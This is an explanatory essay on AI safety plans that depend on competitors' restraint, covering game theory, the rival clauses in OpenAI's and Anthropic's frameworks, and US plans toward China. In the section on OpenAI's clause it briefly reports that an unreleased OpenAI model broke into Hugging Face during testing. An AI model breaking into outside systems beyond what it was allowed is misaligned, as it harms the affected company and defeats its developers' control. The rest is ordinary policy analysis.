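# Safety plans that assume competitors will also restrain themselves in AI races

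## What it means for a safety plan to depend on rivals

An AI safety plan sets out what a company or government will do to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. The company or government controls some parts of the plan, such as how long to test a system before selling it, but it doesn't control its competitors. If the plan's success depends on what competitors do, the plan contains a rival assumption, which is a stated or unstated claim about how they will behave. "We can safely wait, because the others will wait too" and "we can't safely wait, because the others won't" are both rival assumptions, and the second needs checking as much as the first.

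The companies that write these plans are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes these developers as firms that use an extraordinary amount of computing power. A developer's main planning document is its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. For instance, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the framework may call for filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of the model. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill digest at CalMatters.

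Restraint means slowing, delaying, securing or withholding AI development or release for safety's sake, despite some competitive disadvantage. Racing means going ahead without such restraint. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for a few months can therefore lose its whole lead.

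Investors did not seem to mind. WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*, described the rise as a rebound from a slide the week before. One day's trading is weak evidence of what customers will do when a rival's newer model is on sale while Anthropic's is still unavailable.

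Anthropic also argues in its framework that safety itself will suffer if one developer pauses while others continue, because the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the means to do safety research. That may be right, but it depends on an accurate forecast of what other developers will do, and a company with a product to sell has an interest in predicting that rivals won't pause.

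Companies could in principle agree to restrain themselves instead of relying on forecasts of each other's behavior. But Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, might prevent a coordinated pause. So each company is left guessing what the others will do.

### A three-month delay

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each finished training a new model. Alder's testers find that users can trick its model into helping with cyberattacks, and that a reliable fix will take three months. Birch's model is about as capable and has the same weakness. Alder's managers decide to delay their release by three months. They have no agreement with Birch, but they expect Birch to delay too, and they write their plan on that assumption.

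Alder planned for the case in which both companies delay. Each then gives up three months of sales on its new model, but neither loses ground to the other, and both models reach the public with the fix in place.

If Alder delays and Birch releases, Alder's customers spend three months trying out Birch's model, and some of them sign contracts. Attackers also get a capable model with a known weakness in its defences. Alder bears the full commercial loss from waiting, but the public gets only part of the benefit.

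Suppose instead that Alder releases its model while Birch delays, because Alder's managers are afraid to wait. Alder gets the customers, attackers use Alder's model, and Birch's managers have a reason not to wait next time.

If both release their models, neither gains a lead, because they started even. Both earn the revenue they would have given up, and the public is exposed to two unprotected models.

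Made-up numbers can illustrate how much Alder's delay reduces the risk in each case. Suppose that one unprotected model on the market for three months brings a 4% chance of a serious attack, and that two bring a 5% chance, because an attacker who has one has little use for a second. With the fix in place, the chance is close to zero. Alder's absolute risk, the whole risk that its own model poses, is 4% whatever Birch does. Its marginal risk, the part that its model adds to the risk from rivals' models, is 4 percentage points if Birch delays but 1 point if Birch releases.

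The choice between these two measures can determine whether a safety plan prevents a release. Suppose each company has a rule against releasing anything with a risk above 2%. If the rule applies to absolute risk, neither company releases. If it applies to marginal risk, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If each expects the other to release, each calculates a marginal risk of 1% and releases, and the public faces a total risk of 5%. If each expects the other to wait, each calculates 4% and waits. Both forecasts come true, so in either case each company could cite the result as proof that it had judged its rival correctly. A marginal standard is defensible, since a delay that removes one percentage point of risk does less good than a delay that removes four. But it requires each company to predict what its rival will do, and acting on that prediction helps make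 it come true.

Alder's promise can also be either unilateral or conditional. A unilateral commitment binds Alder whatever rivals do, such as a promise not to release until the fix works. A conditional commitment binds it only while rivals meet a stated condition, such as a promise to hold back for as long as Birch does. Real companies use both. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic unilaterally to admitting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's, but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies and governments. Anthropic's framework likewise separates what the company expects to do regardless of competitors from what it will do only under stated conditions about them.

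A safety plan can depend on rivals even if its commitments are unconditional. Suppose the stated purpose of Alder's plan is to keep AI help from attackers until the fix is ready. Even if Alder fully keeps its unilateral promise, the plan will fail in that purpose if Birch releases before then. A conditional promise has a different weakness, because somebody must judge whether the condition holds. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

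### Two games that are easy to confuse

How much Alder's managers should care about their forecast depends on what they want. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two standard ways to describe their situation.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If Birch delays its release, Alder can take the market by releasing first. If Birch releases, Alder would lose customers by waiting. Birch's managers reason the same way, so both companies release and end up worse off than if both had waited. Even knowing Birch's plans would not change Alder's decision.

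In an assurance game, restraint is best if the rival restrains, and racing is best if the rival races. Alder's managers would rather wait alongside Birch than win the market with a model that might cause a disaster. They would also rather release than wait alone. Here the forecast decides everything. (The literature also uses the names "stag hunt" and "trust dilemma" for this game.)

| Outcome | Alder's ranking in a prisoner's dilemma | Alder's ranking in an assurance game |
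|---|---|---|
| Alder releases, Birch delays | 1st | 2nd |
| Both delay | 2nd | 1st |
| Both release | 3rd | 3rd |
| Alder delays, Birch releases | 4th | 4th |

Only the top two places in the ranking change. Which game Alder is in depends on what its managers would do if they were certain that Birch would wait.

What a plan can reasonably contain depends on which game the rivals are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint would go against Birch's own interest, so a plan that counts on it needs some further reason, such as a law that punishes early release or a fear of retaliation in the next round. In an assurance game, good information about Birch can be enough. A conditional commitment can also be enough if Birch believes it, because it removes Birch's fear of waiting alone.

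Writers on AI disagree about which description fits. When staff at leading developers began calling for a slower pace in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma, because it could lead to war or to an AI that nobody controls, and no state wants either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the same ranking as the right-hand column above.

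Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how a forecast can change a decision. American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad, so they build. With the same values and fears, they would hold back if they thought the chance of China building it was 5%.

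Neither label fits every case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how each of two states would choose between pausing and racing, given the other's choice, when racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control is very high compared with the benefit of winning, both states pause regardless, so neither needs to predict what the other will do. If it is low, both race regardless. This range of cases includes the prisoner's dilemma and is largest when the states are closely matched. In between, the states face an assurance game, in which each pauses only if the other does. In the fourth case, the leading state prefers to pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races.

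That fourth case should worry anyone who writes a plan like Alder's. Alder's managers may sincerely prefer joint restraint and assume that Birch's managers do too, when Birch, a little behind and short of cash, would release whether or not Alder held back. The finding about close races is also a concern for an industry whose leaders are a few months apart, though a model of two states competing for supremacy applies only loosely to companies competing for customers.

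The size of the danger can also change which game competitors are playing. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play has a higher payoff in every round, and with no risk of disaster, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Two safe players do better over the whole race only once the maximum risk that unsafe play can build up passes about 13%, and even then unsafe play remains tempting in each round. Two companies that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which game they are playing, even if both act in good faith.

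This has become pressing in late 2026 because the heads of the leading companies now endorse slower development but say that no company can do it alone. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition to that effect in the summer. In September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that development needs to slow, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

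However, "No company can do it alone" is true in both games, because waiting alone comes last in both columns of the table. It doesn't show whether these companies would hold back if they were sure the others would too, which is what a rival would need to know. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. A yes would suggest an assurance game, while a no would mean that Anthropic's objection to a pause doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

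### Two ways to be wrong

Alder's managers can misjudge Birch by trusting it to hold back when it will race, or by racing against it when it would have held back.

If Alder trusts Birch to hold back and Birch races, Alder loses sales, customers and perhaps its place among the leaders. The public is also less safe, because Birch's unprotected model is in use and Alder has probably not prepared for that, such as by warning the likely targets of an attack. If Alder is the more careful company, people who worry less will also make the next round of decisions.

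A company that races when its rival would have held back gives up a safer outcome, which in an assurance game is the one both companies prefer. In the invented figures above, the risk rises from near zero to 4%, or to 5% once Birch stops waiting.

A state can err by trusting a rival that races or by racing against a rival that holds back, and the two errors are seldom equally bad. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with scores. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those scores, trusting a rival that races loses one point (0 instead of 1) and racing against one that holds back loses eight (2 instead of 10), so a state should hold back even if it is far from sure that its rival will. They chose the scores to make a point, and someone who thinks that falling behind means ruin would replace the 0 with a large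 negative number. The break-even belief, which is the lowest probability of rival restraint at which holding back is the better choice, depends on those judgments.

Alder's shareholders and staff bear most of the loss if Alder wrongly trusts its rivals to hold back, but if it races when they would have held back, much of the added danger falls on people who had no say in the decision. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore race too readily.

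The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If Alder waits and Birch releases a model, Alder's sales team will know within a week. But if Alder releases first, Birch has every reason to follow, even if it would otherwise have waited. When it does, Alder's managers will take Birch's release as confirmation that they were right not to wait.

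## Finding the assumption in a company's safety plan

Alder's assumption about rivals was easy to find because its managers wrote it down. Published safety frameworks can run to twenty pages or more, and they rarely include a sentence labelled as a forecast about competitors. A reviewer can start by searching for words such as "competitor", "baseline", "marginal", "comparable", "industry-wide" and "lead". Some hits will be explicit clauses about what the company may do if a rival behaves in a certain way. Others will be definitions that compare the company's model with others on the market, so that a rival's release can change the result. The hardest assumptions to find are unwritten. For example, a release date may make sense only if a rival releases in the same month.

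If a plan has an explicit clause about competitors, a reviewer should ask what triggers it, who decides that it has been triggered, what the company may then do, and what it must tell the public. The reviewer should also ask what happens when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, which will often be the case.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting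 unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

A clause headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI loosen these requirements, subject to four conditions, if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could significantly raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI may adjust only the safeguards for that system's capability area, so a rival's unprotected cyber model would not justify weaker protection against biological misuse.

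OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. Its staff can test a rival's public model by trying to get dangerous help out of it, but they can't see how the rival monitors its users or protects the model from theft. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. If so, OpenAI will seldom be able to confirm much about a developer that keeps its model on its own servers. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, are easier to check because outsiders can test how well the safeguards hold.

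The next condition is that the adjustment not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. OpenAI gives no number for this. In the Alder and Birch example, a second unprotected model raised the chance of a serious attack from 4% to 5%, and a manager under pressure could call one point small. If four companies followed the first and each added one point, the total would reach 8%, although each of the four could say it had made no meaningful difference.

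OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, which gives customers, regulators and rivals a chance to object. But the clause sets no deadline, so an acknowledgement after the release would satisfy it.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to validate that claim. OpenAI says this is to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition prevents OpenAI from simply matching a careless rival. But if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective, and only the condition about overall risk would still prevent a steep reduction. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could reduce their safeguards to just above the least careful developer's and still meet this condition.

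OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Under its general procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The ordinary safeguards stay in force until OpenAI confirms that a rival has acted. If it doesn't know what rivals are doing, it therefore keeps those safeguards, and risks trusting a rival that is in fact racing.

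Rivals' deployments can also affect ordinary releases. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a release's safeguards are good enough, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, based on a review of rival models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence about their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies here. OpenAI promises to publish its general reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce that a rival's conduct was decisive. A reviewer who read only the marginal-risk clause would miss this factor, which can affect every release above a threshold.

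The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A second model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, concluded that Astra had met that threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. A reviewer should check whether the rewritten framework keeps the clause before relying on the 2025 wording. The clause also matters more than it did in 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical models. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the clause covers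 Critical systems, so a rival's recklessness could in principle loosen that requirement too.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using and developing its Preparedness Framework alongside the new document. It also commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. A rival's release or pause could be one of those conditions. An internal reviewer, or a regulator with the power to request this documentation, should check it for assumptions that the public documents leave out.

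### Anthropic's move from a promise to conditions

Anthropic began in September 2023 with a commitment that didn't mention rivals: it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the promise. In the terms used above, this was a unilateral commitment about absolute risk. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

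Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise. Anthropic's reason, as described earlier, was that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed its policy because of a forecast about its rivals.

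Anthropic's policy now has a table listing the company's own plans, which don't depend on other companies, alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks all frontier developers would have to follow these recommendations to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and it says it cannot commit to following them alone.

The difference is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish its findings. The industry recommendation is for a developer to make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by a leading state, will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive.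 Anthropic's plan is mostly a list of work, and a company could finish all of it without achieving the result that the industry recommendation calls for. That shortfall is roughly the risk Anthropic is prepared to take if other companies don't join in.

One of the recommendations also assumes that rivals will restrain themselves. Anthropic would base security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. That would make security cheaper, but only as long as every member can be trusted not to steal from the others.

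### The three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's conditional commitments. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research could plausibly account for a doubling of the pace of AI progress, to two years' worth in one. If a normal year multiplied a model's effective scale (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

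In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Although this duty starts only with clear evidence, it ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

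The scenario called "Competitors have strong safety measures" requires strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does. The scenario does not apply if even one competitor has poor safeguards or keeps good ones secret.

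The last scenario, "General upleveling", can apply at any level of capability. It applies when there is strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a measure that reduces the risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match that measure, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

Suppose that Alder had adopted Appendix A, that its new model and Birch's were both highly capable, and that Birch kept quiet about its safeguards. Alder would not be in the lead and would have no strong evidence that Birch was careful, so nothing in the appendix would require it to wait. This situation is close to normal in an industry whose leaders are a few months apart. Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in version 3.1. Under the current policy, it would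 strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it has not committed to pausing in those cases.

When a company doesn't know enough about its rivals, Appendix A removes a duty to delay, whereas OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place. Anthropic therefore risks racing against a competitor that would have held back, or that was already holding back and couldn't prove it.

These definitions began to matter in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's data and found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations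 for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear which model, if any, is now "highly capable" under Appendix A. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

The episode also shows how hard it would be to apply the same test to a competitor. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the line by July. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, later read METR's findings as showing that it had.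 These people reached different conclusions even with access to Anthropic's private data, and Anthropic has no comparable data about OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its competitors have just as little data about Anthropic, which withheld some of its own figures because they might help other developers to move faster.

### When marginal risk carries the argument

Appendix A concerns delays. A different part of the policy covers the opposite case, in which Anthropic wants to go ahead although the danger is high. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models. If it concludes that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own share is small, Anthropic must explain four further things in the report:

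- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models in use or advancing them further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

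This is a real check because people who don't run the business now also approve the argument. Its weak point is that the policy doesn't define "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who would otherwise have the final say, makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

Outside review is required only in some cases. Anthropic must get it if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewer sees almost everything, publishes its disagreements, and comments on whether the redactions were reasonable.

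Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis also assumes that rivals will do the same thing whatever Anthropic does, since it describes the risks from other companies' systems as "unavoidably posed". If a rival would have waited for Anthropic, part of that rival's risk was avoidable, and the calculation understates Anthropic's share of the risk.

### Clauses and definitions at other companies

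Google DeepMind made a similar distinction a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, saying they do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. This condition is broader than OpenAI's because the passage set no standard of evidence about rivals and no minimum level of protection.

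Other companies took rivals into account in how they defined risk. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. Under a literal reading, a model that only matched what a competitor already offered would not qualify. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, included an assessment of how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's threshold for biological and chemical weapons likewise depended on what a model added to publicly available research and tools. Companies revise these documents often, so a reviewer should check whether the newest version has the same wording.

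Comparisons of this kind are easy to overlook because they seem to be about measurement. Suppose Birch releases an unprotected model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, and Alder has an equally capable one. Compared with the models on the market that week, Alder's adds very little danger. Using a baseline from a fixed date avoids this problem, because a rival's later release can't lower the measured danger of the company's own model. OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic assesses help with novel weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release can still affect what the company decides to do about the danger, through clauses like those above.

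The table sorts the clauses by what they require. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe the versions of February 2025.

| Clause | What triggers it | Who judges | What then changes | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adjustment | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards in that area may fall, but must stay above the rival's | That OpenAI has made an adjustment, with information to support the comparison |
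| OpenAI, baseline risk | Rivals deploy models above a threshold | OpenAI's leadership, on its safety group's advice | The judgement of whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient | General reasons for major releases |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Anthropic delays until it can show that risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Regular Risk Reports, with redactions |
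| Anthropic, strong competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk | Anthropic | Anthropic delays until it matches them | Regular Risk Reports, with redactions |
| Anthropic, upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a better measure at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it | Regular Risk Reports, with redactions |
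| Anthropic, marginal risk | Industry-wide risk is high, but Anthropic argues that its own share is small | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the argument is major | Anthropic may go ahead | Comparison with competitors, benefits and advocacy, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind, adoption by others | Other developers do or don't adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind | Whether it applies some of its own measures | The clause requires nothing |
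| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, comparison with existing tools | Similar help is already available elsewhere | Each company | The danger it attributes to its model | The definitions require nothing |

In every row, the company that judges the evidence about its rivals also benefits from a favourable answer. Anthropic requires extra approvals from higher up, but the decision stays within the company's own governance.

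### Questions that expose unstated assumptions

A plan with no clause about rivals can still depend on them. These questions help to find out whether it does:

- Would the release date move if the main rival announced a six-month delay, or released its own model tomorrow? If either would change the date, the date contains a forecast, and the plan should state it.
- Which attackers must the security withstand, and why are the others missing? A company may have left out a competitor or a foreign state because it expects them to behave.
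- What does the company compare its model's danger with? If the comparison is with "existing tools", ask for the date.
- What happens if nobody can find out what rivals are doing? The answer reveals which of the two errors the company would rather risk.
- Does the case for going ahead require the company to stay near the front? If it does, ask how far behind it could fall before its safety research or its influence suffered.
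- Who can rewrite the trigger? Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and it says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both revisions may have been improvements, but a rival can't rely on a trigger that moves twice in four months.

### The dispute over conditional clauses

Critics say that Anthropic broke a promise. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin describes the text accurately. The 2023 promise is gone, and Anthropic says openly that it can't make an equivalent one now.

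It is less clear whether that amounts to breaking a promise. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document. It published the new version and explained the change, and it had already warned in a footnote to the older version that a rival's conduct might lead it to lower its requirements. It is probably fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it. For a rival, though, the difference is small. If Birch's managers had been willing to wait because Alder had promised to, they would want to know that Alder couldn't cancel the promise just before it became hard to keep.

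On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its old policy's thresholds for automated research. Two weeks later it replaced that policy, and within nine months it had met the new policy's threshold. The thresholds differ, so the old policy would not necessarily have forced a pause in November. The timing also doesn't prove a motive, and Anthropic did accept real burdens under the older versions, including strict filters on biological questions. But the timing does suggest that companies are most likely to drop a unilateral promise when it is about to constrain them, and a reviewer should read the remaining promises in other companies' frameworks with that in mind.

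The other complaint is that conditional clauses let the least careful company set the standard. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, described an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of them will always refuse. The objection is strong against the scenario about competitors with strong safeguards, which a single careless developer can stop from applying. It is weaker against the rest of the policy. Anthropic's own plans apply whatever the least careful company does, so that company can only release Anthropic from the duty to go further. The objection is partly right about OpenAI's clause, since the rival's safeguards become the reference point, but OpenAI must stay above them and must not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

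Anthropic argues that a developer which pauses alone lets the least careful developers take the lead. This is true only if the rivals who go ahead have weak protections. If one developer pauses and an equally careful rival takes the lead, the first developer loses money but the public is no worse off. The argument therefore justifies going ahead only against reckless competitors, yet Appendix A also imposes no duty to delay when competitors are careful but can't prove it.

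The defence also holds only if a pause would leave Anthropic unable to do safety research. A short pause seems to have had the opposite effect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that during the recent six-week delay in training, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. In a year-long pause, however, Anthropic would lose customers and the revenue that funds its research.

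It is harder to judge how much influence a company would lose by falling behind. Calvin's list includes a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". But Mowshowitz, discussing Amodei's November essay, notes that Amodei accepts that a company can still encourage better industry practices from second or joint first place. If so, a company that falls slightly behind loses less influence than the policy's reasoning implies. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also encourages others to race by competing at the front, a harm that the argument against a lone pause leaves out.

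Anthropic's own conduct suggests that the disagreement is about how long restraint should last. It has unilaterally adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while The Straits Times reported that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic believes that restraint by a single company can do some good, but that it becomes harmful at some point between a short delay and a long one. The policy doesn't estimate where that point lies, so a reviewer can't tell whether the argument rules out a lone pause of three months or only one of three years.

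## Finding the assumption in a government's AI plan

Governments rarely publish anything like a safety framework, so a reviewer has to piece the plan together from speeches, trade rules, fact sheets and officials' remarks after a summit, which are often inconsistent. To find the assumption, the reviewer can ask which claim about the rival would make the plan fail if it proved false. This works better than searching for words like "baseline".

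American plans for dealing with China rest on four assumptions. Some plans assume that China will not hold back, so American restraint would be pointless or dangerous. Others assume that China cannot keep up, which leaves time to be careful at home. Plans for agreed limits assume that China will reciprocate, and deterrence plans assume that fear of sabotage will stop a state from racing. Many plans combine several of these assumptions.

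### Plans that assume the rival will not hold back

At the end of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, gave a fuller reason in November, when he said that Chinese models were to blame for AI-based attacks and that American companies' place at the frontier was the best defence, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

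Bessent's argument depends on a forecast that Chinese developers will keep releasing capable and dangerous models, and would be much weaker if they stopped. Trump's argument depends much less on what China will do. He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, and that the country in the lead shouldn't open up to its rival. If he is right about what China wants, he is turning down a slowdown that China would accept, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game. His refusal is therefore mainly evidence about the United States, and a company that cites it as evidence that China will race has misread it.

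Beliefs about the prize can matter more than forecasts about the rival. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. In an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applied the model of Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, to remarks like this one. He argued that such remarks amount to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement that both sides would rationally accept. If a plan rests on such a belief, a reviewer should ask why a lead of a few months would settle the contest for good.

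### Plans that assume the rival cannot keep up

Amodei offers the clearest plan of this kind. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him saying this would give them "breathing room" for a slower pace. In November he asked Congress to combine safety rules at home with tighter export controls. According to The National, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because it competes with Chinese developers.

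The plan works only if the controls keep China behind and the lead is long enough for the safety work. A reviewer can compare the lead with Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a frontier model is allowed to help build its successor.

In September, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two. Measurements of released models give smaller figures. The engineer Sebastian Raschka published estimates in December 2026, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his method in Japanese. Raschka used one fixed version of a benchmark index so that changes in the tests couldn't distort the comparison. For each open-weight model, he compared the date its developer published the weights with the date a public closed model had reached the same score.

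By this measure, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. The measured lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate made in the week of a Chinese release will make China look closer than one made a month later.

The gap is wider in some skills than in others. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). General scores can mislead. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, came close to the American leaders on popular benchmarks, but its cyber skills were far behind in a British test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months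 behind overall and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models.

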